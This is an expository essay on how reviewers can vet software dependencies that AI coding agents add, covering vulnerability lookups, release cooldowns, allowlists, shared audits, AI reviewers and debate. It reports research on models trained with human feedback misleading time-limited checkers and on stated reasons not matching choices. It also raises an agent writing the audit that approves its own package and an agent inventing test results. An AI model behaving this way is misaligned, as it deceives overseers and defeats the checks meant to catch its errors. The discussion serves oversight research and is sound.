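A vulnerability lookup checks a package's name and version against a database of published security flaws, as GitHub's dependency view does. The reviewer does not have to judge the package. Singla and colleagues used this kind of lookup to find agents' known-vulnerable choices, so the same check would have flagged all of them, usually with a fixed version to switch to.

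An agent can also use such a lookup before it chooses. *State of Dependency Management 2025* (Plate and Compagna, 2025), a report for the security company Endor Labs, found that only one in five of the dependency versions that AI coding assistants recommended were safe. Giving agents security tools roughly tripled the safe share, which would bring it to about 60 percent. The report counted a version as safe if it existed and had no known vulnerability, according to Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *80% of AI-Suggested Dependencies Contain Risks*, so a safe package could still be a poor fit for the project.

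Endor Labs sells security tools that connect to coding agents, so it benefits from both parts of this result. The tools can also look up the same facts that the researchers used to score the answers, so some improvement was to be expected.

The threefold improvement began from a starting point much worse than the record of real pull requests. Plate and Compagna found known vulnerabilities in 49 percent of the versions that agents imported, whereas Singla and colleagues found them in 2.46 percent of agents' choices. Agents in real projects can often take a current version from the package manager, which may explain part of the difference. The improvement is therefore better evidence that lookups help than that four in five of agents' everyday choices are unsafe.

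A warning may also create more work for the reviewer, especially when the nearest safe version is a new major version. GitHub's *Dependabot alerts are now assignable to AI agents for remediation* describes how users can assign such a warning to Copilot, Claude or Codex, which then drafts a fix. Users can assign several agents to the same warning and compare their fixes. GitHub cautions that these fixes may be incomplete or cause new problems and tells users to review them, so the reviewer may also have to judge a second agent's change.

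A lookup is no help with flaws that nobody has published yet, or against a malicious release that came out this morning.

### Waiting before accepting a release

Many package managers, now including the main ones for JavaScript, Python and Ruby, can refuse any release younger than a set age. The wait gives other people time to discover that a release is malicious, and the registry time to remove it. Andrew Nesbitt's *package managers need to cool down* (2026) credits the case for these waits to William Woodruff. Woodruff examined ten attacks and found that eight had lasted less than a week.

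The best evidence comes from *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), which reconstructed 12 attacks on npm and PyPI. In each, someone used a maintainer's stolen account or publishing token to release malicious versions of an existing package. The 41 malicious releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. A strict one-day wait before installing new releases would have kept out 36 of them, and a seven-day wait 40. None of the releases with a known removal time stayed online longer than two and a half days, so a three-day wait would have worked as well as a seven-day one.

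These are attacks that somebody discovered and wrote up, so slower attacks may be underrepresented. A seven-day wait would not have stopped the event-stream attack, which was much slower. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* acknowledges that waiting does little against a back door that lies dormant or a maintainer who sabotages their own package. Datadog Security Labs points out that waiting also doesn't help with accidental flaws in releases that are already old.

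Waiting also delays security fixes. The software developer Simon Willison, who supports waiting periods, calls this the one counter-argument and suggests watching closely for security announcements. Some tools exempt security fixes automatically. GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026) announced a three-day wait in Dependabot, GitHub's program for updating dependencies, but security updates are not delayed.

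*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* raises a different objection, that people who wait rely on others to install the release first. How much this matters depends on who finds the malicious code. If security companies' scanners find most of it, everyone could wait with little loss of protection. If victims find it, a wait that everyone adopted would delay the discovery to some extent. The attacks Santos-Grueiro studied go back to 2018, before most package managers offered a waiting period, so they can't show what would happen if everybody used one.

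Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, found that only 135 of 1,462 popular projects with Dependabot had set a waiting period by the end of April 2026, before waiting became the default. The most common period was seven days. Of the 75 projects that set one purely for security, 43 were responding to a warning from another automatic check.

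Dependabot's wait does not cover a coding agent that adds a package itself, because the agent runs the package manager directly, so the package manager needs its own waiting period. The JavaScript package manager pnpm has had a one-day wait by default since version 11, but it accepts a younger release when no suitable release is old enough. If an attacker registered an invented name less than a day ago, every release of the package would be too young, and pnpm could install one anyway. In current versions, setting the waiting period explicitly makes it strict.

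### Whether the release came from the usual place

Santos-Grueiro also tested an optional pnpm rule that blocks a release if the evidence of its origin is weaker than it was for an earlier release of the same package. Many projects publish through an automated system that leaves a signed record of where the package came from, but an attacker with a stolen password may upload a release without that record.

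The rule flagged 17 of the 41 malicious releases, including all five that a one-day wait would have let through, so the two measures together would have kept out all 41. But the attackers had the access to add evidence that would have got 15 of the 17 past the rule.

The rule also blocks legitimate releases. It prevented pnpm 10 from installing the latest version of 16 of the 1,000 most popular npm packages. Fourteen of those failures were caused by one release, semver 6.3.1, a security fix that a maintainer had published by hand. Of the 4,516 public projects that Santos-Grueiro found using the rule, 994 had made an exception for that release. A maintainer's manual upload and an attacker's can leave the same record, so someone who knows the project has to decide which it is.

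### Approved lists

An allowlist names the packages that a project or company permits. Software can then reject any pull request that adds a package not on the list. The reviewer doesn't need to know anything about the package, but someone had to know enough about it to approve it for the list. The bank whose security team inspected libraries before anyone could use them had this kind of process.

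Linux distributions do something similar on a larger scale. In a distribution such as Fedora, a maintainer reviews a change before updating the distribution's own version of the package, whereas anyone can install a new release from npm or PyPI seconds after its author publishes it. Nesbitt writes that these maintainers tend to notice when a change adds an obviously suspicious installation script, though this is an impression rather than a measured rate. There seems to be no study of how many bad packages approved lists keep out, or how many good ones.

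If the list approves particular versions rather than whole packages, it can also keep out malicious updates, but someone then has to examine every new version, including urgent fixes. In March 2026 an attacker took over the account of the lead maintainer of axios, a popular JavaScript package for web requests, and published a malicious version, 0.30.4. A list that approved only the maintainers' own 0.30.3, rather than axios by name, would have kept it out.

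An approved list can also shut out better packages. If the list contains only one date parser, the agent can't add a better one that came out last year, even if the agent knows about it and the reviewer would have liked it. The team may never notice the omission. An agent restricted to the list may also write its own code instead, which is not always easier to judge than an unfamiliar package.

PackMonitor can use an approved list instead of the full PyPI list. The model could then name only approved packages in its installation commands, but the reviewer might never learn which other package it would have suggested.

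### What still gets through

The table applies four of these checks to cases like those described earlier. It assumes a strict seven-day wait and a list that approves packages by name.

| Would the check stop it? | Existence check | Vulnerability lookup | Seven-day wait | Approved list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An invented name that nobody has registered | Yes | No | Nothing to install | Yes |
| An invented name that an attacker registered three weeks ago | No | Only if someone has reported it | No | Yes |
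| An old version with a published flaw | No | Yes | No | No, if the package is approved |
| A malicious release of a popular package that the registry removes within hours | No | Not at first | Yes | No, if the package is approved |
| The malicious event-stream release, a month after it appeared | No | No | No | No, if the package is approved |
| A harmless package that duplicates one the project already has | No | No | No | Only if it is not approved |

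The package in the PromptMink case existed and had no malicious code of its own, so it would have passed several of these checks. A lookup that included its dependencies could have flagged the malicious one if the database listed it. A waiting period might have helped if the release was very new, but only some package managers apply the wait to transitive dependencies.

An approved list would probably have stopped this package, since few companies would have had a reason to approve something so obscure. But it would also have stopped a harmless package from an equally obscure author. Like rubber-stamping, a list doesn't separate good packages from bad among those it leaves out, because it rejects them all. That may be acceptable for a bank but not for a small team that needs something unusual.

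### Scoring whether the project needed a package

In the table's last row, nothing is wrong with the package except that the project doesn't need it. Singla and colleagues propose to test agents on such decisions with DepDec-Bench, the benchmark that includes the date-parsing and signature tasks described earlier. Each task gives the agent a fixed copy of a project and asks for a change. There are four kinds:

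- The project already has a suitable package, and the agent should use it.
- The project lacks something it needs, and adding a permitted package is justified.
- The agent could add a package, but the programming language or the project's own code is enough.
- The agent has to change a version and should avoid any that are forbidden or have a known flaw.

The benchmark would run the project's tests and then score the dependency choice separately. An agent would get credit for reusing a package only if the program loaded it when run, not if the code only mentioned it. The agent would lose points for adding unnecessary packages. If the agent chose a bad version, the benchmark would record whether the nearest acceptable one was a patch, a minor or a major version away.

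Agents would face each task with and without a stated policy. When the prompt includes the rules, the score measures whether the agent can follow them. The benchmark still applies its own rules when the prompt leaves them out, so that score measures what the agent does by default. An agent that did well only when given the rules would be useful to a company that has written its rules down, but riskier for one that hasn't.

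Scoring by unstated rules, like using an approved list, can reject sound packages. In the signature task, an agent that is not given the policy fails if it uses a package not approved in the benchmark, even if that package is sound. Singla and colleagues plan to include tasks that vary in subjectivity.

The proposal is a design and reports no scores for any agent. Singla and colleagues plan to compare leading models with simple rules, such as always preferring what the project already has. They also plan pairs of tasks that differ only in whether the project already contains a suitable package. An agent that always adds a package, or never does, would fail one task in each pair, so neither habit could be mistaken for judgement.

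A good score would give a company some reason to trust an agent's choices on average, but the reviewer of the invoicing program could not learn from it whether this particular date package was a good choice. The people who built the benchmark can mark an answer right or wrong because they studied the project and its packages beforehand, which the reviewer has not had the chance to do.

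## Ways to supply the knowledge the reviewer lacks

A reviewer who has not studied a package can rely on someone who has, such as a stranger who audited it for another company or a colleague who works in the field. AI systems can also help by explaining the agent's choice, reviewing it or arguing against it. But the reviewer still has to decide how far to trust this help, and may not know enough to do that either.

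### Shared audits in Rust

Mozilla's cargo-vet tool lets Rust programmers share package audits. According to Mozilla's *cargo vet*, people don't ordinarily audit open-source packages because it is too much work, so the tool spreads the work across many projects.

Setting up cargo-vet takes about five minutes and requires no auditing, according to Mozilla's *How it Works*. The tool puts every package the project already uses on a list of exemptions, which the team can shorten later. It then automatically checks each proposed change and rejects any that adds code no trusted organisation has audited, including new versions of existing packages.

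Suppose the invoicing program were written in Rust and the one line the agent added brought in four Rust packages. Cargo-vet would reject the change unless it found an audit for each. It would then search the audits that well-known organisations have published. If Google had audited two of the packages, the developer could add Google to the project's list of trusted auditors, but someone on the team would still have to read the other two.

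If another version of a package has already been audited, the auditor only has to read the differences. For example, instructions from Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, describe auditing version 0.4.0 of the package rustyline-derive by reading how it differs from the audited version 0.6.0. The package const-sha1 has no earlier audit, so the developer has to read all of it. Mozilla's *Performing Audits* explains that cargo-vet also counts the lines someone would have to read to clear each exemption and lists those with the fewest first, though these are not necessarily the riskiest packages.

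An audit covers only what its author checked for. Cargo-vet's two standard levels are "safe-to-run", for running a package on a developer's own machine, and the stricter "safe-to-deploy", for finished products. Google's *Open sourcing our Rust crate audits* (2023) advises projects to consider how their own requirements relate to what an audit recorded. Neither level covers whether a project needs the package, so a date parser could pass both and still duplicate one the invoicing program already has.

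Cargo-vet keeps audits in the project's own files, and a developer can submit an audit in the same pull request as the package. A coding agent could therefore write the audit that lets its own choice through. Mozilla's safeguard is to require approval from the people responsible for the audit folder, who should be project leaders or a security team. If they approve an agent's audits without reading the code, they are still rubber-stamping the agent's choices.

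The commenter farnz (2025) notes in *Supply-chain-attack risk* that another tool, cargo-crev, aims to crowdsource review. Individual programmers publish signed reviews, and each user decides whose reviews to trust. This could cover packages that no large company uses, but the user has to judge the reviewers. Reviews also go out of date. When one user checked cargo-crev's own dependencies, 87 packages passed and 113 needed a new review.

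There is little evidence on how much these tools cover. The *cargo-vet* page on Lib.rs, a directory of Rust packages, shows 13,866 downloads in one month in early 2026. Many of those may be automated, and downloads don't show how many packages anyone has audited. Because cargo-vet lists exemptions openly, researchers could measure coverage by counting them in public projects. They would need a separate test, with faults planted in packages, to find out how often audits catch problems.

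### Scores and badges

A score can summarize many facts about a package in a form that a reviewer can read in seconds. OpenSSF Scorecard, from the Open Source Security Foundation, automatically checks a project's repository for such things as whether anyone reviews changes and whether the project is still active. It scores each check from 0 to 10 and combines the results into an overall score.

The total Scorecard score is a poor predictor of reported security flaws. *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?* (Zahan, Shohan and colleagues, 2023) used Scorecard results to predict the number of reported flaws in npm and PyPI packages. The models explained only 9 to 12 percent of the variation, and packages with higher totals had more reported flaws. Good practices are unlikely to cause flaws, so the reason is probably that well-run packages are often popular, and more people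 look for flaws in popular packages. A reviewer therefore shouldn't take a high total as a sign of few flaws, but the individual checks can still be useful. For example, one checks whether the package is maintained, which developers in the 2020 survey considered important.

Hassnain, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Cargo Sherlock*, designed a score for Rust packages that shows the reviewer which assumptions it rests on. Each assumption has a penalty, which is higher the less reasonable the assumption seems. The program looks for a set of assumptions that implies the package is safe and has the lowest possible total penalty. That total is the package's score.

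| Argument that Alice's package is safe | Cost |
|---|---|
| Simply assume it | 100 |
| It has many downloads (30), and if it has many downloads, it is safe (20) | 50 |
| Bob is trustworthy (5), which makes his package safe (10). Alice is trustworthy (20), which together with the safety of Bob's package makes hers safe (10) | 45 |

The program would report 45 and show that this depends on trusting Alice and Bob. A reviewer who doubts Alice could raise the cost of trusting her from 20 to 30. The argument from downloads would then have the lowest cost, at 50, and the reviewer could decide whether to accept it instead. By default, a passed audit has a cost of only 5, while the argument from downloads has a cost of at least 25. Hassnain and colleagues chose these defaults by trial and error, so the score is better for finding what needs checking than for measuring risk.

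They tested the program on imitations of the 100 most downloaded Rust packages, which had different names and authors and few downloads. It gave most of them the worst rating but rated 25 safe, probably because it found that those 25 did nothing except return a result and had only safe dependencies. The imitations contained the original, harmless code, so the safe ratings were not clearly wrong, and the test can't show how well the program detects malicious code. The program also gave the worst rating to faster_log, a real malicious imitation of the package fast_log. It rated the genuine fast_log medium severity, so a strict reviewer might have refused both.

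Hamer and colleagues suggest a badge for people instead of packages. GitHub and the registries would award it to contributors who are well connected to other developers, using a formula that Hamer and colleagues fitted to their survey. The formula only weakly predicts how closely developers say they would review a person's code, and it does not predict whether the code is safe. A reviewer would therefore learn from the badge roughly whom other developers trust, and the maintainer who planted the back door in liblzma might well have earned one.

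### Sending the change to someone who knows the field

A project can also send the choice to a person who has the missing knowledge. The Fuchsia project, which develops an operating system at Google, lets any trusted developer audit a package for the two standard levels. Only a designated group of specialists may audit "unsafe" Rust code, for which the compiler can't guarantee correct use of memory. Any trusted developer can record that a package has no unsafe code, which leaves the specialists more time for the packages that need them.

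Reviewers can also reuse specialists' work. With cargo-vet, an auditor can record that a package fails a requirement, and that record overrides any exemption. A cryptographer who rejects a signature package would not have to reject it again when an agent proposes it the next month.

A company with 100 developers could probably staff this specialist review, though a volunteer project may not have a specialist at all. At the company that He and colleagues studied, each active developer opened about 44 pull requests a month. If 1.3 percent of those added a dependency, as in Twist and Zhang's count, 100 developers would send the specialists about 58 requests a month, or nearly three per working day. At 3 percent, they would send about 133 a month. Reviewing those at half an hour each would take about 66 hours, less than half of one person's working time. This estimate combines one company's volume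 with a rate from public projects, and a request with many packages would take longer.

Sending all new dependencies to the same few people would also help them learn. Bosu and colleagues found that reviewers' comments became more useful over their first five or so reviews of a file. A small team that handles every new package would soon see the same packages again, while other reviewers might see each one only once.

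Software can easily detect that a manifest has changed, but deciding who should review the change is harder. The invoicing team might send a date package to any experienced programmer and a signature package to a cryptographer, but a package's name doesn't always show what it does. An AI system could suggest a reviewer. Sending a date package to the cryptographer would do little harm, but labeling a security package as routine would be worse, because nobody with the right knowledge would then see it.

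### Asking the agent to explain its choice

Agents often weigh alternatives while they work, but this reasoning is usually lost once they have written the code. In *Agentic Code Review*, the software engineer Osmani suggests having the agent record its goal and the alternatives it ruled out, and attaching this record to the pull request. The reviewer of the date package could then see what the agent could have chosen instead.

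The record may not give the agent's real reasons. In tests by Twist and colleagues, models' stated rankings of libraries poorly predicted which ones they chose. An accurate list of alternatives could still help the reviewer, even if the agent wrote it after choosing.

More seriously, an explanation can make people accept bad advice. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) gave people advice on tasks such as law-school admission questions, using an AI system about as accurate as the people were on their own. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong, and did not improve the combined accuracy of person and AI. If the same happened with packages, explanations would lead reviewers to approve more good and bad choices alike, without helping them tell the two apart.

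Training can make a model's mistakes harder for reviewers to catch. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared models before and after training on human feedback, a standard method that rewards answers people rate highly. After the training, the models were no better at the study's programming problems, but people with limited time to check the programs accepted wrong ones 18.3 percentage points more often.

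Explanations reduced over-reliance in five studies when they made the AI's answer easier to check. In the studies, reported in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023), 731 people solved mazes with help from an AI system that was sometimes wrong. In hard mazes, people accepted fewer wrong answers when the system highlighted its route, because they could see whether the line crossed a wall. In easy mazes, the highlighting made little difference, since people could find the route themselves. Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations improve people's decisions only to the extent that they help people verify the AI's answer.

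Much of what an agent might say about the date package is more like an argument than a highlighted route. The table gives some examples.

| What the agent might say | How a reviewer could check it without knowing the package |
|---|---|
| "The parser you already have can't read these dates" | Give that parser one of the dates |
| "It adds only three other packages" | Count the new entries in the lock file |
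| "The main alternative gets time zones wrong" | Ask for a date that shows this, and run both packages on it |
| "It is mature and well maintained" | Read the release history and bug reports, which takes judgement |
| "It is the standard choice for this kind of project" | Ask someone in the field |

A project could require agents to supply checkable claims, each with the test or command needed to check it. The reviewer would have to run the check or have an independent system run it, because an agent that invents a package could also invent a test result. The agent could also choose only checks that favour its package. Even if its time-zone example is real, for instance, the alternative may be better in every other way.

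The reviewer could also ask the agent to argue against the package. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) tested a similar approach in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness — Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong*. People who checked factual claims with a model's explanations relied too much on the explanations when these were wrong. Asking the model to argue both for and against each claim reduced this over-reliance, but people still did no better than with a search engine. A list of a package's pros and cons may therefore be less useful than a link to its bug tracker.

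### AI reviewers

Osmani cites GitHub's figure that more than one in five code reviews on the site already involve an agent. An AI reviewer can read the date package's code and search the invoicing program for another date parser, which the human reviewer has no time to do.

*How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, Osmani and Morgan Westlee Lunt, 2026) is the most detailed account from a large AI company. Claude writes about 90 percent of Claude Code. In July, a version of Claude that works inside the chat program Slack was responsible for 65 percent of the team's product engineering pull requests, according to *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026). The team aims to merge most pull requests with at most one person involved, who can be the author.

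Before a pull request exists, Claude runs the tests, and a second agent reviews the change without seeing the first agent's conversation. Once the pull request is open, several agents look for bugs in parallel. Other agents vote on each finding, and the author receives the findings that pass, in order of severity. A separate review covers security, and an unresolved finding from either review prevents the merge. Another program estimates the risk of the change and decides whether zero, one or two people must approve it. After the merge, Anthropic's own staff use the new version before most customers get it, and the team can quickly undo a bad change.

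From June to September 2026, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share that the team had to undo fell by more than 40 percent. This is good evidence that quality did not collapse under the process. It doesn't show which layer was responsible, because the models that wrote the code may also have improved. The share of undone changes is a poor measure of how good the package choices were, as are the reversals that He and colleagues counted. Anthropic sells both Claude Code and an AI review product, so it benefits if the process looks good.

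The review product may still improve on what people were doing. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026), customers say that their developers are stretched thin and skim many pull requests instead of reading them thoroughly. Osmani reports that with the AI reviewer, the share of Anthropic's pull requests getting a substantive review rose from 16 to 54 percent, and that engineers marked fewer than 1 percent of its findings as wrong. But engineers may not have checked every finding they left unmarked, and the 1 percent figure does not include problems the reviewer missed.

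The article drew attention for its claim, as summarised in InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), that nobody keeps a complete mental model of the code, meaning an understanding of how all of it fits together. This is weaker than the claim in InfoQ's headline. It is also easy to believe, because even before agents existed, few people could have understood the whole of any large program, and hardly anyone had read all the packages it depended on.

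Whether anyone needs such a model depends on the decision. To judge the date package, a person or an AI tool has to know that the invoicing program already has a date parser, what the company's rules are, and why earlier developers avoided a particular package. The reviewer doesn't need to understand the whole program. An AI reviewer can search for the existing parser. It can learn the company's rules if someone has written them down, but the earlier developers' reasons may exist only in somebody's memory. Wang notes that code review also helps a team build a shared understanding of its code, so a process that reduces human reading has to build that understanding in some other way.

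In an earlier essay, from June 2026, Osmani raised an objection that applies to processes like this one. If one agent writes the code, another reviews it and a third judges the result, all three may confidently agree on the same mistake, especially if they come from the same family of models. Osmani would let machines do most of the reading but have people decide whether a change is worth making. Adding a dependency seems to be such a decision.

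AI reviewers can also waste effort. InfoQ mentions a pull request that went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight, and a reviewer that spent most of its effort on code that predated the change. The programmer paddo (2026) writes in *Claude Reviewing Claude* that the team's reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink.

The team also turns each past incident into a test for the reviewer, and keeps a change to the reviewer only if the reviewer then scores better on these tests. This works less well for packages, because a team may never have discovered a bad choice. Such a team could instead make up cases, such as an unnecessary date parser or a package with a malicious dependency, and count how many the reviewer catches.

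### When author and reviewer make the same mistakes

Paddo's main objection is that every AI reviewer in Anthropic's account is Claude. A second opinion helps most when it comes from a reviewer who makes different mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI reviewer misses 30 of 100 bad packages. A second reviewer with the same error rate but unrelated mistakes would miss nine of those 30. A copy of the first reviewer might miss 24 of them, and taking a vote among more copies would help little.

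Paddo looked for such differences in five weeks of records. In 51 cases, a model from another company reviewed a change after Claude had. In 29 of them, it found at least one serious bug that Claude then confirmed. One bug counted a refund twice, and another let one user read another user's files. About a quarter of the second models' findings were wrong.

Paddo describes these numbers as rough. Twelve of the 29 cases came from one large pull request, and some of the bugs may have appeared after Claude's review. The numbers also lack a comparison with a second review by Claude, which might have found some of the same bugs. Paddo's other tests give a better reason to expect shared mistakes. Claude Opus attempted one programming change four times and failed the same two tests each time, while Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. On a different change, though, no model from any company succeeded.

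Osmani describes an engineer who ran four AI review tools on 146 pull requests. The tools flagged 617 places in the code, and 93.4 percent of those places were flagged by only one tool. Osmani takes this as a reason to use different tools together. It would be a stronger reason if we knew how many of the findings were correct, because tools that raised false alarms at random would also rarely agree.

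Models from different companies can share mistakes too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Errors were especially similar among the more accurate models, even those from different companies.

A reviewing model from another company might question most of the distinct package names that an agent invents, because few of the names invented in Churilov's study were common to all five models. But the shared names came up far more often than the rest, and the reviewing model might accept many of them. A registry lookup can check whether a package exists regardless of which model suggested it.

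A preference for popular packages is harder to check with a second model. If the writing model and the reviewing model both learned from tutorials that recommend an outdated date package, they may both approve it. The reviewing model would be more useful if it had information the writing model lacked, such as the package's recent bug reports or the company's list of past problems, and this may matter as much as choosing a different model.

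### Critiques and debate

In the scalable-oversight experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people who could question an unreliable AI assistant did better on exam questions than the assistant alone or people without it. This is encouraging for a reviewer whose agent is often right but sometimes wrong, although answering an exam question is simpler than choosing a package.

A model can also write a critique that points out possible faults for a person to check. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model to criticise code. On code with naturally occurring language-model mistakes, evaluators preferred its critiques to those of paid human reviewers 63 percent of the time. The model also caught more bugs than the reviewers did, but it reported some problems that did not exist. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model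 alone and reported fewer nonexistent problems.

Critiques of this kind should help with the part of a dependency choice that is visible in code. If a critic points to a line where the date package mishandles leap years, the reviewer can test that claim. But a critic can easily say "this package may be abandoned" about almost any package, so a reviewer could soon learn to ignore such warnings.

In a debate, two advisers argue for different answers and a judge decides between them. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) tested this with human debaters in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, using questions about stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. Judges were right 84 percent of the time after a debate, compared with 74 percent after talking to a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

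*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used language models as debaters on the same kind of question. Human judges were right 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent when they had neither the story nor a debate. For judges that were weaker models, accuracy rose from 48 to 76 percent. Making the debaters more persuasive helped the judges answer correctly, whereas more convincing models misled people in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, which had no opponent to expose weak arguments.

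Other results are less favourable. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) found no improvement when people read prepared arguments and counterarguments. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) found that debate helped model judges when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but results were mixed when both sides had the same information.

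In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, the judge couldn't see the story, but the debaters could quote it, and software marked which quotations were genuine. The reviewer of an unknown package is like that judge, since the agent can read the package's code and documentation, which the reviewer usually hasn't read. In a similar debate about packages, one agent could argue for the new date package and another for the project's existing parser. A program would confirm that the lines of code they quoted were real and that their tests gave the results they claimed.

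Packages would be harder to judge through debate than stories. Each question about a story had one right answer, and the evidence for it was in the text. Two date packages may both be acceptable, and no document can show whether a maintainer will still fix bugs in three years. If both debaters overlook a third, better package, the judge may never hear of it. Debate also can't reveal hidden malicious code unless one of the debaters finds it.

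Another problem is that sound choices far outnumber bad ones, so even fairly accurate reviewers would reject more sound choices than bad ones. Suppose reviewers judged packages as accurately as Khan and colleagues' human judges answered questions, approving 88 percent of sound choices and 12 percent of bad ones. If 246 of 10,000 choices were bad, as in the earlier example, reviewers would approve about 30 of those, and the bad share of approved choices would fall from 2.46 to about 0.34 percent. But they would also reject about 1,170 sound choices. Busy reviewers also don't have time for a debate about every new package, so projects would probably want to reserve debates for choices that could do serious harm.

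There seems to be no published test of debate on dependency choices. The tasks that Singla and colleagues plan would be suitable for one, because the acceptable choices are decided in advance. Researchers could show each task to three groups of reviewers who don't know the packages, giving one group the agent's explanation, another a critique and the third a debate. They could then compare how often each group approved the good and bad choices, and how long it took to decide.
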